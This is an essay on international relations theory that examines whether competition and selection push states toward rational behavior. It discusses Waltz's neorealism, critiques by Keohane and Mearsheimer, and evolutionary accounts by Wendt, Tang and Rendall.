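# Whether International Competition Selects States into Rational Behavior

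## What the question asks and how it can be tested

International relations is the branch of political science that studies how states deal with one another, including why they arm, form alliances, sign treaties and go to war. Many of its theories treat a state as a single actor that chooses sensible means to its ends. This may seem odd, since governments consist of people who disagree, tire, misread events and lose elections. One answer is that the theory doesn't need wise leaders, because in a dangerous world states that act sensibly do better, while those that don't are weakened, are destroyed or learn to change. Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) gave this argument its best-known form. *Rationality in International Relations* (Kahler 1998) surveyed the field and judged that nobody had yet linked acting rationally to surviving.

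Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, observed that when foreign policy analysts ask why the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba in 1962, they usually look for a Soviet goal that would make the move reasonable. Allison granted that this method is useful, but pointed out that the maker of policy is really "a conglomerate of large organizations and political actors". He compared the analyst to someone watching chess on a screen that shows only the moves. Most viewers would assume at first that one player controls the black pieces. After several games, a careful viewer might suspect a loose alliance of organizations, each moving its own pieces by routine, or several players bargaining over every move. For example, the viewer might see a black rook make a move that loses a black knight and gains nothing comparable for black, but makes the rook the chief guardian of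 the palace.

A group can even look less sensible than the people in it. Kahler, drawing on the political scientist Robert Jervis, notes that this can happen when coalition partners push for contradictory goals, when organizations cannot choose a strategy, or when parties with different priorities take turns in office. Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond, whom Kahler also cites, argued that a large organization may instead make better decisions than its members would alone.

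Economists had already met this difficulty with firms. By the mid-twentieth century, they had considerable evidence that managers did not, and perhaps could not, calculate how to maximize profit. As Rendall (2022) recounts in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, some economists responded by looking for an explanation in the market rather than in managers' reasoning. Armen Alchian proposed in 1950 to study which kinds of behavior come to prevail in the market, however firms arrived at them. Stephen Enke used the example of houseflies: the ones inside a warm house on a cold night are no cleverer than the ones dying outdoors. Waltz applied this reasoning to states. The example shows that creatures can end up in the right place without thinking, as the argument requires, but a fly that got in tonight may well be outdoors tomorrow.

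### Anarchy, rationality and coherence

The dangerous world in this argument is anarchic, meaning that no authority above states can protect them or enforce agreements, though it need not be chaotic. A state facing invasion has no equivalent of the court where a firm can sue a cheating supplier, so it must rely on its own arms and any allies willing to help. Selection is any process in which a trait's consequences make it more or less common or influential among the competitors.

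Writers use "rational" in several senses. Instrumental rationality means choosing the means that one reasonably believes will best serve one's goals. In a fuller version, which Kahler borrows from the philosopher Jon Elster, the actor works out which courses of action are open, forms rational beliefs about where each would lead, ranks them, and takes the highest-ranked one. Neither version restricts the goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the example of a madman whose strongest desire is to set off a nuclear war and who knows which button would do it. Pressing the button would serve his goal.

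Realists, who put power and security at the center of world politics, usually include a goal in their definition of rationality. *Reckless States and Realism* (Mearsheimer 2009) defines a rational state as one that thinks intelligently about how to maximize its chances of survival, which includes estimating how other states will respond and looking past the immediate effects. Calling a state irrational may therefore be a criticism of its methods or its aims, and one can be rational when the other is not. Rendall mentions the Melians, the islanders who defied Athens in 416 BC. If they truly ranked honor above survival, their choice may have been instrumentally rational even though Athens destroyed them.

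As-if rationality requires only that behavior match what a rational actor would do, whether or not anyone reasoned that way, and the fly in the warm house meets this standard.

Coherence means having preferences and beliefs that fit together, so that one's choices do not defeat each other. Kiesewetter and Worsnip's *Structural Rationality* gives the example of someone who believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has overcooked the eggs. These beliefs cannot all be true, so she must give up at least one to be coherent. But coherent beliefs can still be false. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman who wants a gin and tonic reaches for a bottle of petrol that she believes is gin. Her beliefs, desire and action all fit together. A government can likewise have a consistent plan and be wrong about the enemy's army.

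### What incoherence can cost

The usual way to show that incoherence is costly is to describe someone who loses money because of it. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes an academic in 1955 who holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. He prefers contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000, to A because it pays much more. He prefers contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, to C because it carries more prestige for only slightly less money, and he prefers A to B for the same reason. The dean charges him $20 for each exchange. After trading A for C, C for B, and B for A, the academic holds his original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

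An academic who knew the dean's whole plan could accept the first exchange and refuse the second. He would then have paid for C, which he prefers to A, and not for something he already had. Gustafsson replies by changing the order of the offers. Suppose the dean first offers to let the academic keep A for a small fee. If he refuses, the dean will offer B, and if he refuses that, C. He keeps A for free only if he refuses every offer. Reasoning backward, he sees that he would take C over A at the last offer, so he would take B at the offer before, since he prefers B to C. His opening choice is therefore between A with a fee and B without one. Because he prefers A to B, he will pay a small enough fee to keep the contract he already has, even though he foresaw every offer.

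A state can get into this position even when every official in it has coherent preferences. Suppose three ministers vote on three policies. One ranks them A, B, C; another ranks them B, C, A; and the third ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The majority's preferences are cyclic, like the academic's, although no minister's are. Jervis also lists this kind of cycling.

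The money pump example establishes that a state with incoherent preferences can be exploited. Such a state loses only if a rival or circumstance presents it with the right offers in the right order, and only if nobody in its cabinet notices after the first round. Historical evidence is needed to determine how often this happens and how much it harms states.

### Three claims that often travel together

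The idea that competition makes states rational combines claims that could be true or false separately. One is that competition eliminates foolish states, typically through conquest by a neighbor, and leaves sensible ones. Testing this requires a list of the states that died and those that survived, plus a measure of how well each had been conducting its foreign policy beforehand. The measure is harder to obtain. Rendall quotes John Setear's comparison of small countries in the Second World War. Germany overran Belgium and Norway but did not conquer Switzerland or Sweden, and it is difficult to believe that Swiss and Swedish diplomacy was so much better. A researcher who counted dead states without accounting for geography would attribute to good policy some survival that was due to terrain.

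A different claim is that states learn, either by changing their ways after mistakes they survive or by emulation, which means copying the practices of competitors that appear successful. States can learn without any of them dying, so the claim isn't weakened if few states die. It can be tested by checking whether governments change course more after defeats than after victories, and whether the practices they copy actually caused the winners' success. Emulation can also hurt the state being copied. French nationalism helped Napoleon conquer half of Europe, but, as Rendall notes, Germany then adopted nationalism and eclipsed France.

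Another claim is that leaders weigh evidence and choose for reasons. John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato defend it in *How States Think* (2023), where a rational state is one whose leaders rely on credible theories of how the world works and settle policy by real deliberation. A state's survival is little evidence of this, so testing the claim requires minutes, memoranda and diaries. *What Makes a State Rational?* (Gluck 2023), a review of the book, shows how demanding the standard is. The record must show more than that advisers met, since they may have met only to agree. It must show that they engaged with one another's views and that nobody coerced dissenters or withheld information. It is also not enough that a policy fits a credible theory, because leaders may have chosen it for other reasons.

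Support for one claim does not establish the next. Rendall makes this point against Waltz's successors, most of whom stopped discussing selection and simply assumed that states pursue security rationally. Selection might explain why states behave as if they were rational, but it gives no reason to expect that they actually are. Nor would careful deliberation by leaders show that selection was at work, since it could come from habit, law or training even in a world where hardly any state was ever destroyed by its mistakes.

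### What selection needs in order to work

A selection argument needs four things to be true, whether selection works through elimination or emulation. States must differ in lasting ways. The differences must affect how states fare. The traits that bring success must persist or spread. And all this must happen faster than the environment changes.

Competition can select for rational behavior only if that behavior persists within a state. If a reckless prime minister holds office in one decade and a cautious one in the next, the government that suffers the consequences of the recklessness may be nothing like the one that acted recklessly. The trait has to be part of something durable, such as an army's doctrine, a constitution or a national ideology.

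Many lasting differences between states may also have no bearing on survival. Rendall observes that Norway, Niger and North Korea all survive, yet it would be hard to name a foreign policy they share. Even when states do die, wise ones may die as well as foolish ones. Kahler reads the psychological research on foreign policy as support for this view, because it shows that distorted decisions are frequent and have mixed consequences for survival.

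Biologists count reproduction as well as survival in an organism's fitness, but states hardly reproduce. Rendall distinguishes a state's "babies", the colonies it founds, from its "students", the states that copy it, and thinks the students matter more. The United States, which began as British colonies, is the only indisputable case of a baby that became a great power. If states don't copy successful ones, the conquest of a foolish state does little to make states in general more sensible, because the others carry on as before.

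Speed is the easiest condition to overlook. In an invented example, half the states in a system are sensible and half are reckless. Each sensible state has a 0.5 percent chance of elimination in a given year, each reckless one has a 1 percent chance, and no new states appear. Although recklessness doubles the risk of elimination, the ratio of sensible to reckless states grows by only about half a percent a year (0.995/0.99). On average, sensible states make up 56 percent of the survivors after 50 years and 73 percent after 200. They reach 90 percent only around year 436, when about one in nine of the original sensible states is left.

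What counts as sensible behavior for a state may well change over four centuries. Waltz, in a remark that Mearsheimer quotes, thought that war may have been "good business" before 1789 but has seldom been so since. If he was right, any habit of conquest that selection had favored in earlier centuries became a liability, and selection as slow as in the example would have left Europe full of states suited to earlier conditions. States could adapt much faster by learning, so it matters a great deal whether they do.

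### Good decisions and good outcomes

Mearsheimer argues that a rational state will sometimes guess wrong and do itself serious harm, because governments hardly ever have complete information, adversaries have an incentive to hide their strength and aims, and nobody can be sure how an army will perform until it fights. He distinguishes these mistakes from folly, in which leaders ignore relevant information or focus on information that is largely irrelevant, though both can end in the same defeat.

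Suppose careful governments go to war only when they have a 70 percent chance of winning, while reckless ones go with a 30 percent chance. Someone who judges them by results will condemn three in ten careful governments and admire three in ten reckless ones. Selection has the same problem, because states are conquered when they are defeated, however well their governments reasoned. Competition can therefore favor good decisions only if they produce better outcomes on average, and only over enough wars for the average to show. Most states fight few large wars. The University of Navarra's review *Los estados son (casi) siempre racionales en política internacional* notes that Mearsheimer and Rosato, who judge rationality by the process rather than the result, still expect a rational strategy to be more likely to succeed.

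People can agree on how a decision turned out and still disagree about whether it was rational, so the outcome cannot settle that question. Germany's and Japan's bids to dominate their regions ended in ruin in 1945. By Rendall's account, Mearsheimer considers them gambles that were rational beforehand, given how secure a state would be once it dominated its region. Rendall finds it preposterous to treat Hitler's foreign policy as a rational attempt to make Germany safer.

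Judging by results would also make the argument circular. If "foolish" just means "what the losers did", foolish states lose by definition and no history could show otherwise. Kahler raises a similar worry about psychological studies of leaders who cling to old beliefs, where researchers may be tempted to infer irrationality from the bad result. Rendall avoids this by defining fitness as a propensity, so a slow gazelle is still less fit than a fast one even if a predator happens to catch the fast one. The equivalent for states is to rate a decision on what the government knew, or could have found out, before the outcome.

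## Waltz's argument that the system rewards and punishes states

Waltz came close to judging rationality by results. In *Theory of International Politics*, he wrote that the rationality of successful competitors "means only that some do better than others", and he counted luck as well as ability and effort among the possible reasons. This makes more sense as a statement of the theory's minimal requirements, which are that some competitors do better than others and that doing worse has consequences. As a definition of rationality, it would make his argument circular.

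Waltz wanted to explain why international politics changes so little. States in China's Warring States period, in ancient India and in modern Europe had different rulers, religions, economies and weapons, yet they armed, allied and fought in similar ways. He concluded that the cause must lie in how states are arranged, which he called the structure of the system. This structure has two main features, anarchy and the distribution of capabilities among states. The system is bipolar if it has two great powers and multipolar if it has more. Ideology, forms of government and the quality of leaders are not part of the structure.

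### Socialization and competition

Waltz called markets and international structures selectors, but added that they are not agents, so they cannot act by themselves. In a market, badly run shops fail because customers go elsewhere, not because some office closes them. Similarly, when Waltz writes that the system punishes a state, other states do the punishing. He described two ways in which a structure affects behavior.

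One mechanism is socialization, the process by which interaction with others brings a state's behavior into line with prevailing norms and practices. Waltz's example with only two people is George and Martha, the couple in Edward Albee's play *Who's Afraid of Virginia Woolf?*. They provoke each other, and their quarrel shapes them both. In larger groups, members ridicule deviants until they conform or leave, and the group becomes more uniform either way. The norm need not be a good one, as George and Martha's unhappy marriage shows.

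The other mechanism is competition. Waltz's example of shoe stores shows how it can work without anyone planning the result. Suppose shoppers like to compare prices and so prefer streets with several shoe stores. A manager who opens on such a street will earn more than one who opens on a quiet road, even if she chose the street because her sister lives there. The store on the quiet road must move or close. After some years most shoe stores stand near other shoe stores, and an observer might assume that their managers reasoned carefully about location. Waltz's general rule was that competitors either emulate those who do better or "fall by the wayside".

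### From firms to states

In chapter 5 of the book, Waltz assumed that states want to survive, because survival is necessary for almost any other goal. He called this assumption a radical simplification. Beyond survival, states' aims could range from conquering the world to being left alone, and some states might even prefer to merge with others. He also treated each state as a single actor, though he said that real states pursue "many goals, which are often vaguely formulated and inconsistent". He therefore didn't claim that competition had already made states coherent.

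Leaders may see what the structure rewards, fail to see it, or see it and do something else. When Waltz says that the structure selects, he means only that states which "conform to accepted and successful practices" are more likely to rise to the top and stay there.

In Chapter 6, Waltz applies this to the balance of power. States are in what he called a self-help system, where those that look after themselves less well than others put themselves in danger. Fear of that danger leads states to balance, meaning that they arm or form alliances to check a threatening power. Enough balancing produces a rough equilibrium, even if every state would have preferred to dominate. Waltz stressed that this argument does not assume that all states are rational or constant in their aims. It would fail only if they all lost interest in preserving themselves.

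Waltz also expected competitors to become alike, and he offered this as a test of the theory. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, the major continental powers and Japan copied its military staff system. Britain and the United States did not because, Waltz argued, they stood outside the immediate arena of competition. For a harder case, he chose the early Soviet Union. The Bolsheviks came to power despising diplomacy, and Trotsky expected to issue a few proclamations and shut the foreign ministry. By 1922 Lenin was telling his foreign minister to avoid big words at the Genoa conference, and the Soviet Union was making deals with Germany.

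Waltz knew that states seldom die. He would bet on states over large companies to still exist in a hundred years, "perhaps even on Uganda". This is awkward for his argument, which borrows from economists such as Armen Alchian, who could point to frequent bankruptcies.

### Waltz's reply to Keohane

The political scientist Robert Keohane doubted that selection could have much effect when so few states disappear, and he thought that Waltz's theory rested on an assumption of rationality after all. In *Realism, Neorealism and the Study of World Politics* (1986), Keohane lists broadly rational behavior among three assumptions that realists have shared since Thucydides. Waltz replies in the same volume.

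In that reply, Waltz said that he and Keohane differed over rationality only "semantically". He avoided the word because it suggested finely calculated decisions, which nobody should expect from political leaders. He also had a substantive reason, which was to keep selection "in a position of central importance". He did not see why a low death rate among states should prevent selection from working. In an oligopoly, an industry with a few large firms, most firms survive, but their fortunes depend on how well they compete. Great powers also come and go, though not often. A state may behave as it pleases, but it will fare badly if some of the others make reasonably intelligent decisions. Waltz thought this was enough incentive to make most states behave sensibly.

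Waltz describes states as "sensitive to costs", Shai Feldman's phrase, and allows that for convenience this could be called an assumption of rationality. His selection argument was supposed to replace that assumption, but it justifies a mild version of it instead.

Waltz also conceded that selection works less well in an oligopoly than among many small firms, so an economist who studies an oligopoly needs to know more about the firms themselves. His theory is mainly about great powers, and there have rarely been more than half a dozen at once. By his own account, selection is therefore relatively weak among the states that matter most to his theory. When a state declines but survives, the decline counts as selection only if it reduces that state's influence or leads some government to change policy. A government that loses a province may blame traitors and keep the same policies.

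Keohane was not reassured by the comparison with economics, noting that several economists were themselves unhappy with the gap between the theory of markets and what they knew about how firms decide. He warned that political scientists might be following economists into a dead end. He had also become more skeptical of assuming rationality than in his earlier essay, so he and Waltz may have been closer in their views by 1986 than the exchange suggests.

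### Where emulation belongs

If states rarely die, Waltz's argument depends largely on emulation, and his readers disagree about where emulation fits in the theory. In the 1979 text, he treats it as part of competition. The sentence about emulating or falling by the wayside comes from his account of competing firms, and the copying of the Prussian staff system illustrates how competition affects armies. He turns to socialization only afterwards, using the Bolsheviks as his example.

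Kahler, however, describes the theory's two adaptive mechanisms as Darwinian selection and socialization. If competition works in a Darwinian way, by removing the unfit, then copying must count as socialization. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on Waltz also link copying with socialization, attributing the growing similarity in states' conduct to both. Waltz partly encouraged this reading by calling socialization and competition two aspects of one process, and in his account competitive pressure socialized the Bolsheviks.

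The low death rate of states nearly defeats Waltz's argument if competition means only elimination, but not if it also includes emulation.

What states copy also matters. Under competition, they should copy what works, and the states in most danger should copy first. Socialization may instead lead them to copy whatever respectable states do, useful or not, so a safe country might buy the same fashionable weapons as a threatened one. Waltz's phrase "accepted and successful practices" covers both, but only "successful" has much to do with rationality. His remark that Britain and the United States could safely ignore the Prussian system fits the competitive reading, since a fashion might have spread to them too.

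Emulation, however, requires some of the judgment that selection was meant to make unnecessary. A firm can go bankrupt without understanding why, but a general staff that copies Prussia has to notice that Prussia won, form a view of why, and persuade a government to pay for the change. The theory can still do without brilliant leaders, but it needs leaders who can usually tell a practice that helped a state succeed from one that the state merely happened to have.

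### Outcomes and foreign policies

Even if Waltz thought that most states behave sensibly, he denied that his theory could predict what they will do. In *International Politics Is Not Foreign Policy*, Waltz (1996) wrote, "My old horse cannot run the course", in reply to the political scientist Colin Elman, who had asked whether theories like Waltz's could also serve as theories of foreign policy.

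Waltz distinguished a theory of international politics from a theory of foreign policy. The first explains why states in similar positions behave similarly despite their internal differences. The second would explain why states in similar positions behave differently, so it would have to account for those internal differences. In his 1979 book, he wrote that expecting his theory to explain particular policies was like expecting the theory of gravitation to explain the path of a falling leaf, which also depends on the wind and the leaf's shape.

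The other half of Waltz's explanation came from economics. Under perfect competition, he observed, if someone builds a better mousetrap, every mouse catcher will soon use it, because the market drives out those who don't. An economist can then predict behavior without knowing anything about the particular firms. But Edward Chamberlin and Joan Robinson showed in 1933 that when only a few firms compete, they have room to maneuver and even to manipulate the market. Waltz said that his theory drew on this second kind of market. The theory could explain a state's behavior only if external pressures outweighed the state's internal disposition, which he said "seldom happens".

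This is hard to reconcile with Waltz's claim ten years earlier that most states have enough incentive to behave sensibly. Perhaps "sensibly" covers a wide range of policies, any of which would keep a state out of serious trouble. If so, competition rules out only the worst blunders and leaves the rest to domestic politics, which is a much weaker result than making states rational. The oligopoly analogy also implies more indeterminacy than Waltz needed, because, as he acknowledged, Chamberlin and Robinson found that market outcomes were indeterminate as well as the behavior of firms.

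### Mearsheimer's objections

Mearsheimer bases his criticism on this gap between behavior and outcomes. He reads Waltz's theory as having a peaceful baseline, in which rational states guard their positions and see that conquest seldom pays. In his reading, Waltz then departs from this baseline by allowing that states often ignore strategic logic. Mearsheimer even says Waltz "assumes" that states mostly aren't rational. Waltz's text supports a weaker claim, that the theory doesn't need to assume rationality and so can work with both rational and foolish states. Still, by Waltz's standards, states have often acted foolishly. Napoleonic France, Imperial Germany, Imperial Japan and Nazi Germany all sought regional dominance, or hegemony, which Waltz considered self-defeating.

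Mearsheimer complains that such a theory explains too little. It cannot explain why the world wars broke out, for instance, without a theory of domestic politics. He finds this ironic, because Waltz criticized scholars in much of his book for explaining international politics by what happens inside states. Waltz could reply that he claimed to explain only "a small number of big and important things", and that some behavior can still be predicted by asking what any state in a given position would do. His example in the reply to Keohane is China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, which surprised General MacArthur. Waltz argued that almost any Chinese government able to fight would have done so when a great power's army approached its border. He also thought realists would have foreseen the breakup of the wartime alliance in 1945, which Franklin Roosevelt did not expect.

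These explanations are reasonable, though Waltz offered them long after the events. They also assume that a government recognizes a danger and responds to it sensibly. The theory predicts behavior best with this assumption, which Waltz said it did not need.

A more damaging objection is that outcomes depend on how states behave. Mearsheimer asks why anyone should expect balances to form if the states that must form them often act foolishly. Some may misread the threat or respond too late, and others may bandwagon, joining the stronger side hoping to share the spoils. Britain, France, the Soviet Union and the United States failed to balance effectively against Germany in the 1930s. Germany eventually lost, but Mearsheimer thinks it might have kept much of Europe if Hitler had not invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. He adds three cases, taken from Stephen Van Evera, in which no effective coalition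 stopped a rising power: Rome, the Ch'in dynasty in China, and the United States in the western hemisphere.

Waltz's best answer is that the theory doesn't need every state to act well, or to act in time. He expected a disrupted balance to be restored in one way or another, so the theory allows for a decade in which states fail to balance. In a hypothetical case, four great powers face a fifth that wants to dominate them, and any three of the four can stop it. If each has a 90 percent chance of joining the coalition in time, independently of the others, the coalition succeeds about 95 percent of the time. If each has a 60 percent chance, it succeeds about 48 percent of the time. So Mearsheimer is right that outcomes depend heavily on how sensible the states are. But if the four could try three times, with the same 60 percent chance each time, they would succeed at least once in about 86 percent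 of cases.

That improvement depends on all four states still being there for the third attempt, but France fell in June 1940. The reply works well when aggressors are slow or defenders can absorb an early defeat, but badly when one lost campaign removes a member of the coalition.

Bismarck is a difficult case for both Waltz and Mearsheimer. Between 1862 and 1870, Prussia won three wars and the other powers failed to stop it. Waltz discussed these years in his reply to Keohane, although Mearsheimer writes that Waltz says nothing about them. Waltz wrote that, given the structure of Europe, few people would have thought beforehand that Germany could be unified without a general war. The structure also led him to expect a counteralliance after Bismarck allied with Austria-Hungary in 1879, but France and Russia did not conclude one until 1894, four years after Bismarck left office. Waltz took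 the delay as a measure of Bismarck's skill. He wrote that structures "shape and shove" but that people can successfully resist them.

Waltz's allowance for exceptionally skilled statesmen is sensible in Bismarck's case, but it makes the theory hard to refute. If a balance of power forms, that supports the theory, and if one doesn't, a skilled statesman may have prevented it. Waltz accepted that nobody could say precisely when coalitions would change, and he recommended a variety of tests instead of a single decisive one.

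Mearsheimer applies the same objection to Waltz's claim that multipolar systems are more prone to war than bipolar ones. If rational great powers would avoid fighting each other in either system, he argues, the world wars must have been caused by Germany's folly and not by the number of great powers. Waltz has a good answer in his 1979 argument that states in a multipolar system are uncertain who threatens whom and who will deal with the threat. Even careful governments can then misjudge, so the structure could make war more likely without making any government less rational. Waltz admitted that he could not say how much of the peace after 1945 was due to bipolarity and how much to nuclear weapons.

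Mearsheimer's remaining objection bears most directly on what competition rewards. He argues that when some great powers are reckless, a prudent state can't rely on deterrence, because a rival may attack when it ought not to. It can't rely on allies either, because they may be foolish too. Its safest course is to become much stronger than everyone else, and it may even have to start a war. He suggests that Germany's neighbors would have done better to attack it in 1936 than to wait. He acknowledges that arming for protection may also alarm reckless rivals and make them more aggressive.

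Waltz would answer that preponderance is itself dangerous. "In international politics, success leads to failure", he wrote, because other states combine against whichever grows too strong. They cannot easily tell whether the strong state is prudent or reckless, and they have reason to fear it either way. This answer depends on how reliably states balance. If foolish states are slow to combine against a Hitler, they will presumably also be slow to combine against a cautious government that arms early and strikes first. The more recklessness in the system, the weaker the penalty for aggression and the more a sensible state might gain from it. Competition could then reward both strategic skill and conduct that Waltz regarded as foolish.

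Mearsheimer ends by suggesting that the theory is best used as advice about how states should behave. But even advice depends on what the system punishes. For example, a government told to be moderate because other states will balance against excess would want to know how often they do so.

### Whether the effects are consistent

Kahler raises this problem in a more general form. If structural constraints were tight enough, it would hardly matter whether leaders were rational, since any who did not behave as the constraints required would be replaced by others who did. But Kahler thinks Waltz never demonstrated that structures have such consistent and predictable effects. This objection goes deeper than Mearsheimer's because it applies to selection itself. Even severe rewards and punishments will not push states in any particular direction if they favor caution in one generation and boldness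 in the next.

Waltz's own remarks give this objection some force. He wrote that leaders can resist structures, that external pressures seldom dominate, and that outcomes depend on both the structure and the states within it. He argued in his defense that studying one case carefully can add more to confidence in a theory than examining hundreds in haste. This is a good reason to study the early Soviet Union, which shows that competition can change a government that had every ideological reason to resist. But a claim about consistent effects also requires evidence of how often competition does this, which one case cannot provide.

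## Evolutionary theories of international politics and what they say is rewarded

Kahler's doubt about consistent effects has at least two possible answers. The system might reward one kind of conduct for several centuries and then another, or it might always have rewarded something other than the security Waltz had in mind. Scholars who take the evolutionary idea further than Waltz did have argued for each. Their disagreement matters for rationality because no one can judge whether a state chose good means without specifying the end.

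These theories apply the logic of selection to states and make no claim about genes. The evolved psychology of the people who run states is a separate subject. Garlick (2025), in *Evolution in International Relations*, applies evolved psychology to rivalry between groups, and *The evolution of offensive realism* proposes it as a cause of states' desire for power.

### How a trait spreads

In *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999), Alexander Wendt argues that an evolutionary theory must explain more than Waltz's did. It must track a trait over time and explain where new variants come from, how they are selected, and why the selected ones persist. Unlike Hendrik Spruyt, who studied how territorial states displaced city-states and leagues of cities, Wendt takes the state as given and asks how states come to see one another as enemies, rivals or friends. He attributes new attitudes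 to domestic upheavals and the choices of foreign policy makers, and the persistence of established ones to domestic and international institutions.

Selection among states can be natural or cultural. In natural selection, states with an ill-adapted trait disappear and take the trait with them. Cultural selection happens through people's imitation and learning. It includes emulation, such as copying a rival's rifles, but it can also change what states want.

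Wendt thinks natural selection may explain how international politics first became so rough. He rejects Waltz's premise that states are self-regarding before they meet, since selection can't favor a trait that every competitor has by definition. He also points out that people in psychology experiments tend to favor members of their own group, but that this is not a tendency to attack other groups. But a few aggressive states are enough to make politics rough where no institution restrains them, because they prosper at their neighbors' expense and the others either come to behave the same way or don't survive.

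In support, he cites Robert Carneiro's estimate that the number of independent political units in the world fell from 600,000 in 1000 BC to about 200 in modern times. That is a huge decline, but over three thousand years it amounts to a net loss of little more than a quarter of one percent a year, which halves the number about every 260 years. We also can't tell from the estimate what the vanished units did wrong, and many must have been villages that no foreign policy could have saved.

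Rendall doubts that, as a realist might argue, selection eliminated all but the hard-headed states long ago. A state that became less hard-headed later would not have faced a comparable penalty, and the argument also requires that the traits that help a state survive stay much the same for centuries.

In any case, states now die too rarely for natural selection to have much effect on them. Wendt observes that their death rate has fallen dramatically since the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, and that small powers have thrived. Germany and Japan nearly destroyed themselves in the Second World War but recovered. When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, a worldwide coalition expelled Iraqi forces, though most of its members had no selfish stake in Kuwait. Wendt attributes the survival of states mainly to sovereignty, the practice in which states recognize one another's right to exist and so limit their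 aggression.

The remaining mechanism, cultural selection, is much faster, because an idea can spread by imitation within a generation, as soon as somebody demonstrates its success. But Wendt stresses that people's standards of success vary. Conquest, for example, once brought rulers glory but now makes a state a pariah. He cites John Meyer and colleagues, who found that states rapidly became more alike in the late twentieth century without any material incentive tied to survival. This suggests that states copy practices their contemporaries admire, which are only sometimes effective. The copied forms may still have been useful, since a government may set up a ministry for prestige and then find that it needs one.

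In Wendt's account, learning can go deeper than imitation, because actors come to see themselves as others treat them, especially when the others are powerful. A new government whose neighbors treat it as an enemy tends to take on that role, and its response then confirms their fears. Since each side draws a fair conclusion from the other's conduct, they can end up locked in hostility without either making an error of reasoning.

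### From conquest to restraint

In *Social Evolution of International Politics*, Shiping Tang (2010) argues that offensive and defensive realism are each right about a different historical period. Offensive realists such as Mearsheimer hold that a state usually becomes safer by gaining power at others' expense. Defensive realists such as Jervis think this tends to backfire because other states combine against the aggressor. Tang thinks such aggression was rewarded in the earlier period and created the conditions under which it was punished in the later one.

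Mike Norman Economics (2015), a blog, reposted an account of how the change came about. States differed in how readily they tried to conquer others. While conquest was feasible, the conquerors absorbed their neighbors, leaving fewer, larger states. Conquest then became harder, and the idea that it was hard spread from state to state. In this theory, change comes first through elimination and later through learning, and states end up practicing restraint. Tang's book-length version starts with a peaceful world that gave way to one of conquest, dates the turn toward restraint to between 1648 and 1945, and finds that some regions have since become more rule-based.

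The argument that conquest became harder as states grew larger is appealing because the cause of the change comes from inside the system. But the link between size and difficulty needs more support, because if every state doubles in size, the attackers double too. The argument works better if the easy victims are conquered first, leaving states with mountains, good armies or populations that no conqueror can control. The timing also fits somewhat poorly, since the largest attempt at conquest since Napoleon came at the very end of three centuries in which, according to the argument, states were learning not to attempt it.

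Rudloff (2013) used optimization models from economics to derive rival predictions from offensive and defensive realism, then tested them on the major powers from 1820 to 2000. Neither theory had much support over the whole period. Defensive realism did better when the years before the First World War and the years after the Second were tested separately. Tang would expect the later result. But if restraint was already common before 1914, the first half of the twentieth century looks like a relapse, and a steady process of learning shouldn't produce one that large.

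Small states are a further problem for Tang's theory. If size and hard experience keep states safe, weak states should still be in danger, but most are not. Niger would not be hard to conquer, and sovereignty explains its survival better than size does. Tang could reply that governments came to respect sovereignty only after conquest stopped benefiting them. Few scholars have tried to settle this question, and Garlick places Tang's approach on the fringe of the discipline.

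### Influence instead of security

Rendall agrees with Tang that restraint has spread, but gives a different reason for it. He thinks Waltz and Mearsheimer were both wrong to assume that competition among great powers rewards security. Survival is easy for a state. Sweden, Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands all dropped out of great power competition and still exist, while stronger states collapsed. Becoming a great power and staying one is hard. Waltz's theory is about great powers, so it ought to explain which traits take a state to the top, and traits that help a state survive may not be among them.

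Waltz had partly made this move himself when he told Keohane that firms in an oligopoly rise and fall even if they seldom die. Rendall calls this a good reply but says it implicitly changes the meaning of fitness. He makes the change explicit by defining a state's fitness as its expected influence over international relations, meaning its average influence across all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

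Rendall defines fitness as influence rather than power because a state can have power and not use it, as the United States did between the world wars. A state can also have influence it never intended, which he compares to Mrs. O'Leary's cow starting the Great Chicago Fire, according to legend. Under this definition, a trait's success doesn't depend on how many states have it, whereas a biologist would count how many animals carry it. Corner shops outnumber Walmarts but don't shape the market, and more states resemble Romania than Russia. Fitness is also relative, and Rendall quotes Alchian's remark that the award goes to the relatively fastest runner "even if all the competitors loaf".

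Sweden and Prussia show how far influence and security can diverge. After the seventeenth century Sweden stopped competing for influence and had three hundred years of relative tranquility. Prussia gained great influence through repeated struggles and, as the core of a united Germany, made two bids for mastery of Europe that ended with the country partitioned. Anyone who wanted to be safe would copy Sweden. During the Moroccan crisis of 1911 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, complained that if Germany backed down it would be free to "make money without interference and develop into ninnies". Rendall remarks that a man whose priority was security would not have said this. He admits that it sounds perverse to call the Kaiser's Germany fitter than Sweden, but thinks it sounds that way because we associate fitness with well-being.

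In this theory, states vary in resources such as coal, in the institutions that mobilize them, and in what they want, which matters most for risk-taking. Strategic culture, meaning a state's lasting beliefs and preferences about international relations, plays the role that genes play in animals. Institutions pass it on by training and promoting people who share it. Those people need not be seeking influence. Rendall borrows an example from the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who imagined asking a seventh-century Arab warrior why he fought. The warrior would have answered that God willed it, but his conquests would still have spread Arab influence.

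Rendall compares the great powers to gamblers at Monte Carlo. A visitor who sees them bet large sums, and mostly lose, can predict how people at the top tables will play without knowing their motives, because only people who bet large sums sit there.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Of 100 states, 10 are bold and 90 are cautious. A bold state has a 10 percent chance of becoming a great power and a 40 percent chance of ruin. For a cautious state, the chances are 1 percent and 5 percent. On average, 1 bold state and 0.9 cautious states become great powers, so bold states make up just over half of the great powers but only a tenth of all states. An average of four bold states are ruined, and researchers don't study their foreign policy.

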